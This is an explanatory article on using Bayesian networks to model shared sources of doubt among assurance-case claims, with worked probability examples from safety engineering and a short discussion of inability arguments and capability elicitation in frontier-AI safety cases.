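# Bayesian network models of dependence among assurance-case claims, and their critics

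## Assurance cases, confidence and Bayesian networks

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. When that property is safety, as it usually is, engineers call the argument a safety case. The nuclear, rail and aviation industries use such arguments, and AI developers and government institutes have used them for AI models since about 2024. People writing a case start with one broad claim and split it into narrower ones until each is specific enough to check.

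Splitting a claim into narrower ones can hide sources of doubt that they share. If one team checked several of the narrower claims, or one faulty tool produced the evidence for all of them, a reason to doubt one claim is also a reason to doubt the others. Some researchers represent these shared sources of doubt with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with probabilities attached. Critics have found that several of the resulting methods give implausible results.

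### A small assurance case

In an invented example, a computer shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises too high. Its maker wants to claim that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the computer must shut the plant down.

```
TOP CLAIM: the system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands
 |
 |-- Subclaim: the specification covers every condition
 |   that calls for a shutdown
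 |      Evidence: a review by engineers
 |
 |-- Subclaim: the program does what the specification requires
 |      Evidence: test results
 |
 |-- Subclaim: the hardware fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands
 |      Evidence: failure records for the components
 |
 |-- Subclaim: maintenance staff never leave the system disconnected
        Evidence: an audit of the maintenance logs
```

A subclaim is a claim that supports a higher one, usually together with others. The four here form a conjunction, so the top claim follows if all of them are true and the argument fails if any is false, even though the system might still be reliable. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, reads subclaims this way but treats evidence as cumulative. An assessor weighs the items of evidence together and accepts the subclaim above them as settled once their combined weight passes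 some threshold. A real case also needs its assumptions in writing, as the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, notes in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021). The example assumes, for instance, that nobody changes the program after the tests.

### Confidence and doubt

Evidence of this sort rarely makes an assessor certain. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) defines confidence as the probability that a claim is true, where probability measures one person's strength of belief. Doubt is the remainder, so an assessor with 95% confidence has 5% doubt. The same evidence supports many pairs of claim and confidence, with lower confidence in stricter claims. An assessor might be 99% confident that the shutdown system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, but only 95% confident that it fails on fewer than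 1 in 1,000.

It is easy to confuse the two probabilities in that last judgement. The 1 in 1,000 is about the machine. The 95% is about the assessor, and more testing may raise it while the machine stays just as it was. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, distinguish in the same way between uncertainty in the world and uncertainty in the assessment, and they show how much the second can matter. Suppose the assessor has 95% confidence in "fewer than 1 in 1,000" and will commit to nothing more. What is the chance that the system fails the next time the plant needs it? The assessor has not said how bad the system would be if the claim were false, so Bloomfield and colleagues assume the worst: with probability 0.95 the failure rate sits right at 1 in 1,000, and with probability 0.05 the system always fails. The chance of failure is then

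0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095,

or about 1 in 20. This is an upper bound and a harsh one, since a system that misses its target will usually still work most of the time. But nearly all of the figure comes from the 5% doubt and hardly any from the 1 in 1,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, argue that no single measurement can capture confidence. A Bayesian network requires a single number, so anyone who accepts their argument will have reservations about using any such network to model confidence.

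### A Bayesian network by hand

A Bayesian network (or BBN, for Bayesian belief network) consists of a directed graph without cycles and a set of probability tables. Each node in the graph is a variable, and the arrows run from parents to children. Each variable has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Darwiche, in the review article *Bayesian Networks*, points out that the graph and the tables together determine exactly one probability distribution over all the variables.

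The subclaim about the program can serve as an example. Its evidence is a set of tests, and tests need an oracle, which is whatever decides if an output is right (a list of expected results, say). A correct program may fail its tests because the oracle is bad, and a faulty program may pass them for the same reason. That gives three variables and two arrows:

```
  Program correct?        Oracle correct?
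              \              /
               v            v
                Tests pass?
```

Suppose that before any testing the assessor gives probability 0.9 to the program being correct and 0.8 to the oracle being correct. These two variables have no parents, so each of their tables needs only one number. The table for the tests needs four, one for each combination of correct or incorrect program and oracle. The four below come from an example by Rushby.

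| Program | Oracle | Probability of this combination | Probability that the tests pass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.720 |
| correct | bad | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| faulty | correct | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| faulty | bad | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.006 |

The last column adds up to 0.82. This is the marginal probability that the tests pass, meaning the probability before anyone knows the state of the program or the oracle.

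When the tests pass, the assessor uses Bayes' rule to discard the cases in which they would have failed and calculate the probability that the program is correct in those that remain. This is (0.720 + 0.090) / 0.82 = 0.988, so doubt about the program falls from 10% to 1.2%. The same calculation for the oracle gives (0.720 + 0.004) / 0.82 = 0.883, so confidence in the oracle rises from 80% to 88%, although nobody has inspected it.

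The test fails with probability 0.18. Half of that probability comes from cases where the program is correct but the oracle is bad, so a failure lowers confidence in the program from 90% to 50%. If someone discovers that the oracle was bad, confidence rises to 87%, because the bad oracle accounts for the failure. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, calls this pattern "explaining away", in which two independent causes become dependent once someone observes their common effect.

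The multiplication and division behind these results are probability theory, which nobody in this field disputes. The choice of three variables and two arrows is a modelling decision that might be wrong. The 0.9, the 0.8 and the four entries for the tests are judgements that might be wrong even if the graph is right. Rushby is sympathetic to probabilistic methods but sees little value in the final figure, because people find it so hard to supply the probability tables. He would use a network to explore how much each kind of evidence contributes.

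### What a missing arrow asserts

The graph above has no arrow between the program and the oracle, which means that, before the tests, learning that the oracle is bad would not change our confidence in the program. This is a strong assumption, because programmers and testers often work from the same specification, and an error there can put the same mistake into both the program and the list of expected results. Littlewood and Wright think such dependence is likely, so in their own network the specification is a parent of both the system and the oracle.

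Their graph still has no arrow from the system to the oracle, but the gap now amounts to a weaker assertion. Once an assessor knows whether the specification is correct, learning about the oracle says nothing further about the system. The two are conditionally independent given the specification. In symbols, A and B are conditionally independent given C when

P(A, B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

for every value of C.

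"Knows" has to be taken strictly here. In Littlewood and Wright's network, the system's quality is a number, its probability of failure on demand. The test results are conditionally independent of the outcome of formal verification (a logical check of the program against its specification) given that number and the state of the specification. Knowing only that the failure probability is above 1 in 1,000 would not be enough, because some systems in that range are far worse than others. A failed verification would still be a hint about how bad this system is, and so about how the tests will go.

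Littlewood and Wright's graph has only six nodes, but an expert who accepts it is committed to 26 elementary statements of conditional independence. They want the expert to see these statements and agree to them. Darwiche observes that people who build networks from their own knowledge seldom work this way. They draw an arrow wherever they perceive a direct cause, and the right independences follow if they have included all the relevant direct causes. That condition is a weakness for assurance cases, because if nobody thinks of a shared tool, it gets no node, and the graph implies an independence that nobody considered.

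The structure of a tree-shaped assurance case cannot show that different items of evidence depend on the same condition. Each box in the tree connects to only one box above it. Suppose that one contractor reviewed the specification of the shutdown system, ran the tests and audited the maintenance logs. The contractor is neither a claim nor an item of evidence, so it has no box. An author could write the contractor's name beside the three boxes, but no line would join them. Rushby remarks that a structured argument need not be a tree, because one item of evidence can support more than one step. Drawing the extra line records shared evidence, but it does not record a shared condition behind different items of evidence, such as a careless reviewer or a mistaken method.

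The lines also mean different things in the two diagrams. In an assurance case they stand for support and lead from evidence up to a claim. In a Bayesian network the arrows usually run from the state of the world to the evidence, for example from the program being correct to the tests passing. Pearl describes a Bayesian network as a model of the environment rather than of the reasoning process. A careless contractor is part of the environment, so it can have its own node, with arrows to all three items of evidence.

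A reader who sees only the tree may multiply the subclaims' probabilities. Four subclaims at 95% each give about 81% for the conjunction, which is correct only if the four are independent. Researchers have assumed independence for AI too. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the claims in part of a cyber-misuse case as conjunctive and independent, with the caution that its results are for that argument structure.

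### Inability arguments and two kinds of elicitation

Most of the AI cases that matter here are inability arguments, which claim that an AI system is safe in some respect because it cannot do the harmful thing. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, phrase the central claim as "the system is not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They distinguish inability arguments from control arguments, which rely on safeguards, and from trustworthiness arguments, which rely on the system behaving well even though it could do otherwise.

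Their template is about cyberattacks. One possible branch concerns whether a model could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Testers can hardly try this directly, so they use proxy tasks such as capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a hidden token to find. They may automate the tasks, with or without human oversight, or run them as experiments on how much the model helps people. The resulting tree is much like the one for the shutdown system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who specialise in safety assurance, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that one of the template's claims, on novel cyberattacks, rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Their broader complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on the finished model and neglect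 the decisions its developers made while building it.

A model's failure at a proxy task is good evidence of inability only if testers used prompting, tools and training to bring out its best performance, a process called capability elicitation. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) make it an explicit premise that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning (further training aimed at those tasks) and that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant capabilities. If fine-tuning does not reliably bring them out, every proxy-task result that relied on it is in doubt at once.

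An inability argument depends on an upper bound on how badly a model could score on a measure of risk, and *When does capability elicitation bound risk* defines a capability evaluation as something that yields such a bound. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, however, the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible harm, and current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Better capability elicitation narrows the gap, but developers do not always show that theirs is good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tools to avoid underestimating its models. The reviewers gave the developer 50% on this point because it had not justified its methods as comprehensive enough or linked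 them to the efforts of likely attackers.

Expert elicitation means getting probabilities from people by a set procedure, and it is one way to fill the tables of a Bayesian network. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge how often a safety function would fail. The experts gave their judgements after a 20-minute presentation, then again after asking for further information, after seeing everyone's answers, and after a Delphi phase in which they could discuss their decisions. Three experts gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine, as a group, were about 90% confident that the function fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, yet their judgements implied a failure probability of about 1 in 100.

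## How a shared cause changes confidence in several claims

The contractor in the shutdown example could mislead an assessor about three subclaims without making the shutdown system any worse. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, so a faulty one could damage the system itself by putting errors into every part of the program. A Bayesian network can represent both causes, with arrows from the contractor to the evidence and from the compiler to the claims. This difference in where the arrows go changes what an assessor should calculate.

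### Three kinds of dependence

Sometimes one claim bears directly on another, and a single arrow is enough.

```
  Claim A true?  ------>  Claim B true?
```

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, discuss an example of this from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The parent claim is that a dangerous AI function goes out of service within a week. Its subclaims are that monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within a day (48% confidence), that the safety case is revised within five days of detection (81%), and that the system goes offline within a day of the top claim becoming false (56%). Multiplying the three confidence levels gives 21.8%.

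These steps are not independent, since nobody can revise the case in response to an attack that nobody has detected. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is nevertheless exact, because the later figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. The multiplication is then the chain rule,

P(A, B, C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B),

which holds whatever the dependence. Their reading fits the revision subclaim, whose five days start at detection. It fits the removal subclaim less well, because the top claim can become false without anyone noticing. The 56% belongs in the formula only if the assessors had the earlier steps in mind when they gave it.

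Two claims may also have no influence on each other and still share a cause of being false.

```
          Compiler sound?
            /         \
           v           v
  Module A correct?   Module B correct?
```

The modules are conditionally independent given the state of the compiler. Until we know that state, an error in module A is a reason to suspect the compiler, and therefore module B.

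Finally, two pieces of evidence may share a cause of being misleading.

```
  Claim true? ------> Test 1 passes? <------ Method sound?
       |                                          |
       +------------> Test 2 passes? <------------+
```

Here the test method has no arrow to the claim, because the method's quality affects only how strongly a pass supports the claim, not how good the program is.

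### Four modules and one compiler

Suppose that the maker of the shutdown system splits the subclaim about the program into four, one for each module, and that the same compiler translated all four modules. The assessor gives the compiler a 0.9 probability of being sound (all the numbers here are invented). Each module has a 0.98 probability of being correct if the compiler is sound and 0.6 if it is not. The assessor treats the modules as independent given whether the compiler is sound, which would be wrong if the same programmer had written two of them.

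| Compiler | Probability | Each module correct | All four correct | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98⁴ = 0.9224 | 0.8301 |
| faulty | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60⁴ = 0.1296 | 0.0130 |

The last column adds up to 0.843, which is the assessor's confidence that all four modules are correct. The marginal probability that any one module is correct is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.942. Someone without the network could easily get a different probability for all four being correct, in either of two ways.

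| Calculation | Confidence in all four | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the compiler as a node | 0.843 | 0.157 |
| Multiply the four marginals, 0.942⁴ | 0.787 | 0.213 |
| Take the compiler for granted, 0.98⁴ | 0.922 | 0.078 |

Multiplying the marginals understates the probability that all four modules are correct, because it ignores what each correct module implies about the others. The first module is correct with probability 0.942. If it is correct, that is mild evidence that the compiler is sound, which raises the probability that the second is correct to 0.956. The next two factors in the chain rule, each conditional on the earlier modules being correct, are 0.965 and 0.971. An error has a larger effect in the opposite direction. If one module is wrong, the probability that the compiler is unsound rises from 10% to 69%, and confidence in each of the other modules falls from 94%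 to 72%.

The figure of 0.922 is the dangerous one because it halves the doubt and an assessor can arrive at it without noticing. This happens when the assessor lists "the compiler is sound" as an assumption and then judges each module on that basis. Each 0.98 is reasonable if the compiler is sound, but the calculation leaves out the 10% doubt about the compiler.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a notation that would expose this mistake. They write a claim with an assumption attached as a conditional claim, "G given A". The analyst can carry the condition up to the parent claim or remove it immediately by averaging over whether the assumption is true. They mark an assumption as consumed once it has been used, so that nobody discounts for it twice. Their method uses subjective logic,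 which divides each judgement into belief, disbelief and uncommitted uncertainty, but the order of the steps also matters in ordinary probability. Removing the compiler assumption at each module and then multiplying gives 0.787, whereas carrying the condition through the conjunction and removing it once, at the top, gives 0.843.

Which shortcut does more harm depends partly on the number of claims. With 20 modules instead of four, the network gives 0.60. Taking the compiler for granted gives 0.67, still too high by a factor of about 1/0.9, whereas multiplying the marginals gives 0.30. In a large case, assuming independence can produce a figure too pessimistic to be useful, although the error is at least in the cautious direction.

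### When the product is too low, and when it is too high

For two modules the size of the error has a simple formula. Write q for the probability that the compiler is sound, and a and b for the probabilities that a module is correct with a sound and a faulty compiler. Then

P(both correct) = P(first correct) × P(second correct) + q(1 − q)(a − b)².

With the numbers above, the extra term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.38², or about 0.013. A square is never negative, so the product of the marginals is never too high here. It is exact only if the assessor is certain about the compiler or the compiler makes no difference.

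The square appears because both modules respond to the compiler in the same way. In general the last factor is (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂), with one bracket for each claim, and it is negative if the shared condition helps one claim and harms the other. For example, an assessor may not know whether the engineers set the shutdown pressure low or high. A low setting supports the claim that the system never misses a dangerous rise in pressure, but weakens the claim that it seldom stops the plant unnecessarily. Multiplying the marginals for these two claims would overstate confidence that both are true.

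So the product is too low only when the dependence is positive. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, give a precise condition. They call a set of variables associated if any two functions of them that never decrease as the variables increase have a covariance of zero or more. For associated yes/no variables they prove two inequalities:

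P(all true) ≥ the product of the probabilities that each is true,

P(all false) ≥ the product of the probabilities that each is false.

Their results apply to the four modules. Independent random variables are associated, and so are non-decreasing functions of associated variables. A module's correctness is such a function of the compiler and everything specific to that module, because improving either cannot make a correct module incorrect.

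The second inequality matters as much as the first. In the two-module case, a shared compiler raises the probability that both modules are correct by 0.013, and it raises the probability that both are faulty by the same amount.

| | Both correct | Exactly one correct | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, same marginals | 0.887 | 0.109 | 0.003 |
| Shared compiler | 0.900 | 0.083 | 0.016 |

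If the design instead lets either module shut the plant down alone, the parent claim needs only one of them to be correct. Confidence in the parent is then one minus the probability that both are faulty. The shared compiler adds 0.013 to that probability, making it nearly five times as large, so confidence *falls* from 99.7% to 98.4%. With four such modules, the shared compiler raises the chance that all are faulty from about 1 in 88,000 to 1 in 390.

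Reliability engineers call these two arrangements series systems, which need every component to work, and parallel systems, which need only one. Huseby and Dahl prove both results for associated components in *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo. They write that wrongly assuming independence leads to an underestimate of a series system's reliability, and the companion inequality implies an overestimate for a parallel system.

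### Several pieces of evidence for one claim

Evidence for a single claim usually behaves like the parallel system, because a second test is meant to catch what the first one missed. Suppose an assessor starts out 50% confident that a program is correct and 90% confident that the test method is sound. If the method is sound, a correct program passes a test with probability 0.95 and a faulty one with probability 0.05. If the method is unsound, any program passes with probability 0.95.

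| Evidence | Chance that a faulty program produces it | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.140 | 87.2% |
| Two passes, separate methods | 0.020 | 97.9% |
| Two passes, same method | 0.093 | 90.7% |

A second pass adds little when both tests use the same method, because a single flaw in that method can let a faulty program pass both. If the methods are separate, each has to miss the fault separately. Further passes by the same method could never raise confidence above 90.9%, which is an important limit for repeated tests of AI models.

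A shared cause usually weakens the evidence from two passes, but it can strengthen it. The weight of two passes depends on the probability that a correct program passes both, divided by the probability that a faulty one does. A shared cause can raise both probabilities. The first is usually close to 1 already and can rise only a little, while the second is small and can multiply several times over. For an exception, suppose the tests share a worn rig whose only fault, when out of order, is that it rejects half of all correct programs. Faulty programs pass 5% of the time, as before. With the same 0.9 chance that the rig is in order, two passes on one rig favour the claim by 335 to 1, slightly more than the 328 to 1 for two passes on separate rigs.

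Evidence can also be negatively dependent, and engineers may arrange this on purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby treat each line of support as eliminating some of the ways the parent claim could be false. Two lines that each give 49% confidence give 74% together if they are independent, 49% if they eliminate the same possibilities, and 98% if they eliminate entirely different ones. Because the result can vary this much, methods for unknown dependence work with bounds.

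Dependence therefore does not always lower confidence. To judge its effect, an assessor has to know whether the argument needs all of its parts or only one, and whether the shared condition affects them in the same direction.

Herd and colleagues combine independent sources with cumulative fusion, in which uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates, and dependent sources with averaging fusion. By their formula, eight passes and no failures give a belief of 0.8. Two such sources give 0.89 if they are independent and 0.8 if they are dependent. This treats dependence as all or nothing, whereas in the table above a second pass by the same method still raised confidence, though much less than the first. Their definition of independence requires sources to rest on distinct bodies of information, which they note differs from statistical independence. Read literally, it could count two separate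 test runs as independent even if the same faulty tool had scored both.

### Mixed cases

The contractor from the shutdown example produced evidence for three *different* subclaims, which is neither the compiler case nor the case of two tests of one claim. Take two unrelated claims, each starting at 50%, and give each one test by the shared method above. Before any results, the claims are independent. After both tests pass, confidence in each is 82%, and multiplying gives 67.4%. The correct figure for the pair is 71.6%. The claims still have nothing to do with each other in the world, but the assessor's doubts about them now have a common source, so they combine in the way that the compiler's did. (The 82% is lower than the 87% that a claim's own test would give alone, because two passes are just what an undiscriminating method tends to produce. Littlewood and Wright's network for two argument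 legs has a related effect.)

A shared cause can also affect both a claim and the evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities to a network in which, as in Littlewood and Wright's, the specification is a parent of both the system and the test oracle. The specification is correct with probability 0.99. If it is correct, the system is correct with probability 0.99 and the oracle with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, those probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.02. For the tests, they use the same four pass probabilities as in Rushby's earlier example. With these numbers, a faulty system passes its tests 14% of the time. It would pass only 6.5% of the time if the system and the oracle were independent, with the same overall probabilities of being correct. After a pass, the probability that the system is faulty is 0.22% with the shared specification and 0.10% with independence. About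 70% of the larger figure comes from cases where the specification is wrong.

Their report gives the first of these figures as 33%, which cannot follow from its tables. In those tables, a faulty system passes with probability 5% or 30%, depending on the oracle, so no weighted average can exceed 30%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose their numbers arbitrarily, and the shared specification still more than doubles the doubt when the figure is corrected.

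### Common-cause failures in engineering

Engineers who estimate the risk of equipment failure have long had a version of this problem. Their standard tool, the fault tree, is a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could produce it. Portinale and Bobbio (1999), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, regard its assumption that those failures are independent as its major weak point. They convert the tree into a Bayesian network in which each component has only one node, even if it appears in several places in the tree, so the network cannot treat it as several independent parts.

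Portinale and Bobbio use the example of a controller with three processing channels and two power supplies. A failing supply may send out too high a voltage and damage the processors, which a fault tree cannot easily represent. In their network, arrows run from each supply to all three processors. This shared cause of failure is especially serious because the channels are supposed to back one another up. One supply in over-voltage disables a given processor with probability 2/3, and two do so with probability 8/9. For unidentified common causes, they add a "leak", a probability of 0.0001 that the system fails even though every modelled part is working. The leak partly allows for causes the analyst left out, but it does not show which components would fail together.

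Later models give the common cause its own node. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) does this for two components of a satellite antenna. The common cause occurs with probability 0.108 and raises their failure probabilities from 0.019 to 0.187 and from 0.013 to 0.143. These figures imply that both components fail with probability 0.0031, or about 1 in 320. Multiplying their marginal failure probabilities gives 1 in 1,000, and ignoring the common cause gives 1 in 4,000. For backup components, unlike for the four modules, both shortcuts underestimate the risk.

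A simpler and widely used approach is the beta-factor model, which attributes a fixed fraction of each component's failures to common causes. If a unit fails with probability 0.01 and the fraction is 10%, two redundant units both fail with probability of about 0.0011, about eleven times the probability if they failed independently. *Analysing Dependent Failures in a Bayesian Belief Network* (Konovessis, He and colleagues, 2019) builds this model into a network and divides the common causes into categories such as environment, maintenance and design. It applies the model to plugging and abandoning a well, a field with no established database of common-cause failures because projects are few and conditions vary. It therefore starts from generic figures and adjusts them to the facility with a checklist.

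In a lecture on dependent failures, Zio (2025) distinguishes shared equipment, physical interactions in which one system's failure stops another from working, and common-cause failures among components. Physical interactions correspond closely to one claim bearing on another, and common-cause failures to two claims that the same cause could make false. All three types concern equipment that fails, but a network for an assurance case also has to represent tests that mislead an assessor about equipment, whether or not the equipment is faulty.

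## Methods for turning an assurance argument into a Bayesian network

A node in a Bayesian network can have any number of children, so two branches of an argument can share a parent. Whether they do depends on how the analyst draws the graph. Some researchers start with the system and the people who built it, and draw an arrow wherever one condition affects another. Others convert the boxes and lines of a finished assurance argument. A shared contractor or tool has no box in the argument, so a literal conversion leaves it out.

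*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a survey for NASA, examines twelve proposals and classes five of them as Bayesian-network methods. A sixth defines confidence using a different theory but still calculates with a Bayesian network. This section considers these six and a seventh, an older network for nuclear software that the survey does not include.

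### Networks drawn from the development process

Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1997), in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, modelled the judgement of the independent assessor who advises a nuclear safety authority on whether to approve a computer-based protection system. The licensee, which runs the plant, commissions the system from a manufacturer. The network covers only the first stage of development, in which the requirements become a specification for the computer system. Its goal node is the adequacy of that specification, with five values from "awful" to "wonderful".

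| What the nodes describe | Examples |
|---|---|
| Developers | The designers' past competence, their experience, their reputation |
| Process | Performance of the design process, use of design guidelines, commercial pressure, resources, complexity of the problem |
| Checks | Verification by the licensee, verification by the manufacturer, a report by plant experts, the independent assessor's own hazard analysis |

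Many of these nodes come in pairs, with an arrow from an unobservable quality to an observable report. For example, the completeness of the requirements is a parent of the thoroughness of the licensee's verification report. Similarly, the assessor sees only what the manufacturer reports about its checks on the specification, and expects those reports to look reasonably good whatever happened, so a bad report carries more weight than a good one. In one trial calculation, the probability that the specification was "OK" or better started at 64%. A good report from the manufacturer raised it to 75%, and an unsatisfactory one lowered it to 38%.

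Some branches of this network share a parent. The complexity of the licensee's problem has separate paths to the quality of the requirements and to the performance of the design process, so a hard problem lowers confidence in both. The quality of the requirements is also a common parent of four narrower qualities, such as completeness and freedom from ambiguity. Fenton and colleagues compare the overall quality of the requirements to general intelligence, a single variable that accounts for the association between several abilities.

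The licensee, the manufacturer and the independent assessor each examine both the requirements and the specification. The network represents each party's two examinations as separate nodes with no common parent. Learning that the licensee's team did poor work on the requirements therefore does not change the assessor's opinion of that team's work on the specification. The network has no node for the quality of the assessor's own analysis, because Fenton and colleagues thought it too convoluted to have the assessor's team rate itself. The assessor supplied most of the probability tables directly, but the table for one node with five parents needed 324 entries and was still incomplete.

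The same research centre took part in the SERENE project, a European collaboration that published a method manual in 1999. SERENE offers "idioms", small network fragments that recur in many applications and that an analyst can join together. In the idiom that Graydon and Holloway reproduce, the safety of a system has two parents, the frequency of its failures and their severity. The manual gives no table for the safety node and does not tell analysts where to find their numbers. Because the nodes describe a system rather than the boxes of an argument, an analyst could easily give one node children in several fragments, although the published idiom has only two parents and one child.

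In a 2003 paper, Guo drew a network for judging a safety requirements specification against IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The quality of a safety function requirement depends on omissions, misunderstandings, conflicts and the quality of the overall safety requirement. Other nodes represent staff and the complexity of the problem, either of which could plausibly be a shared cause. Guo recommends basing the probability tables on the record of similar systems, the developer's competence and the methods used, but gives no probabilities for the example.

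### Networks that follow the argument

Most later proposals start from the argument itself, and their arrows usually follow its lines from evidence to claim. This leaves out a dependence between pieces of evidence for the same claim, even when they share no team or tool. If a program's correctness is a parent of both its test results and its formal verification, a failed test lowers the assessor's expectations for the verification. If the arrows run from evidence to claim instead, the test results and the verification are root nodes with no link between them, so a failed test doesn't change those expectations.

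Denney, Pai and Habli, in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases*, apply their method to an experimental unmanned aircraft at NASA. The claim is that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The analyst lists the sources of uncertainty in the argument and gives each a node in the network. These include uncertainties about the aircraft, such as whether the specification uses the right formula, and about the argument itself, such as whether its subclaims are enough to support the claim above them.

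Every node has the same five values, from "very low" (confidence between 0 and 0.2) to "very high" (0.8 to 1). For a node without parents, the analyst chooses a mean and a variance, and a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1 gives the probability of each value. For any other node, the mean is a weighted average of its parents' values and the variance is one divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose confidence is 0.8 in the specification and 0.9 in the proof that the program meets it. With a weight of 100 on each, confidence in the computation centres on 0.85, with a variance of 1/200. Raising both weights to 1,000 would keep the centre at 0.85 and reduce the variance to 1/2,000.

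The resulting network is a tree in which each node has at most one child. Two of its starting nodes concern the same Pitot probe, which measures airflow. One represents the probe's low chance of failure and the other its accurate calibration, and the network treats them as independent. A single node represents the whole chain of software behind the proof. If the same chain had verified other parts of the autopilot, a literal conversion would give each proof its own node for that chain. Denney and colleagues list the validity of their independence assumptions and the dependence between argument legs among the unsolved problems.

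Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng (2012) divide an argument into steps that follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model, in which a warrant justifies the move from grounds to a claim. For each step, the analyst copies a standard network pattern and fills in the probabilities. This makes the conversion systematic, but working through the steps one at a time does not prompt the analyst to notice that two of them rely on the same tool.

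Hobbs and Lloyd (2012) write the argument as a network from the outset rather than converting it. Each starting node is an elementary piece of evidence, and the network has the same structure as the argument. All eleven nodes in their example concern a product's safety manual and related documentation, for instance whether the manual defines the system's safe state. No node represents the people who wrote the manual, although a careless author could have introduced errors into several parts of it.

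### Noisy-OR and noisy-AND

Hobbs and Lloyd also recommend two formulas for filling the tables. A claim with five yes/no parents needs a table of 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and few experts could supply them all confidently. The formulas need only one number for each parent and one for all other influences.

Noisy-OR suits a claim that any one of its premises could establish. Each true premise *i* has a probability pᵢ, its link strength, of establishing the claim, and the claim is unsupported only if every link fails:

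P(claim) = 1 − (1 − k) × the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all true premises.

The number k is the leak, the probability that the claim holds even if every premise is false.

Noisy-AND suits a claim that needs all its premises, though perhaps not equally. Here pᵢ measures how much damage a false premise does:

P(claim) = (1 − k) × the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all false premises.

In this formula, k is the probability that the claim fails even though every premise is true. If k is 0 and every pᵢ is 1, both formulas reduce to ordinary logic.

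An assessor is rarely certain of the premises, so the network averages over their possible states. Take one premise with confidence 0.9 and link strength 0.17, and an independent one with confidence 0.5 and strength 1. Noisy-OR with no leak gives

1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 1 − 0.847 × 0.5 = 0.5765,

or about 0.58. The assessor is nearly sure of the first premise, but it has so little bearing on the claim that it lifts confidence only from 0.50 to 0.58. A leak of 0.1 would raise the result to 0.62. Noisy-AND with the same figures gives

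(1 − 0.1 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.983 × 0.5,

or about 0.49.

Hobbs and Lloyd's own table for one claim about the safety manual fits noisy-AND with k = 0. The claim is that information for application developers is available. If the manual omits the development constraints, confidence falls to 0.4 of its previous value. The corresponding fractions are 0.6 for the scope of the product and 0.2 for the safe state. With confidence of 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0 in the three premises, the result is

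(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6) × 1 = 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.8096,

which matches the 80.96% that Graydon and Holloway obtained from a network tool.

These formulas contain an independence assumption that the graph does not show. Noisy-OR assumes that the links fail independently, so two premises that are certainly true, with link strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, give a confidence of 1 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.97. But if both premises are passes on proxy tests, either link could fail because the tests do not resemble real use. In the worst case, the weaker link works only when the stronger one does, and confidence is only 0.9. A shared parent for the two premises would not help, because the premises are already certain. The analyst would have to make the relevance of the tests a parent of the claim and write a different probability table.

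### Belief theory for the definition, a network for the calculation

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, define confidence using belief theory (also called Dempster–Shafer theory). Like the subjective logic that Herd and colleagues use, this theory divides a judgement into belief, disbelief and uncommitted uncertainty.

For safety cases, Guiochet and colleagues set disbelief to zero, so confidence in a claim is a number g and uncertainty is 1 − g. Because the two add up to 1, ordinary network software can process them as if they were probabilities. However, the model cannot represent evidence against a claim. A low g means that a claim lacks support, and a claim that the evidence contradicts can score no lower than one with no evidence.

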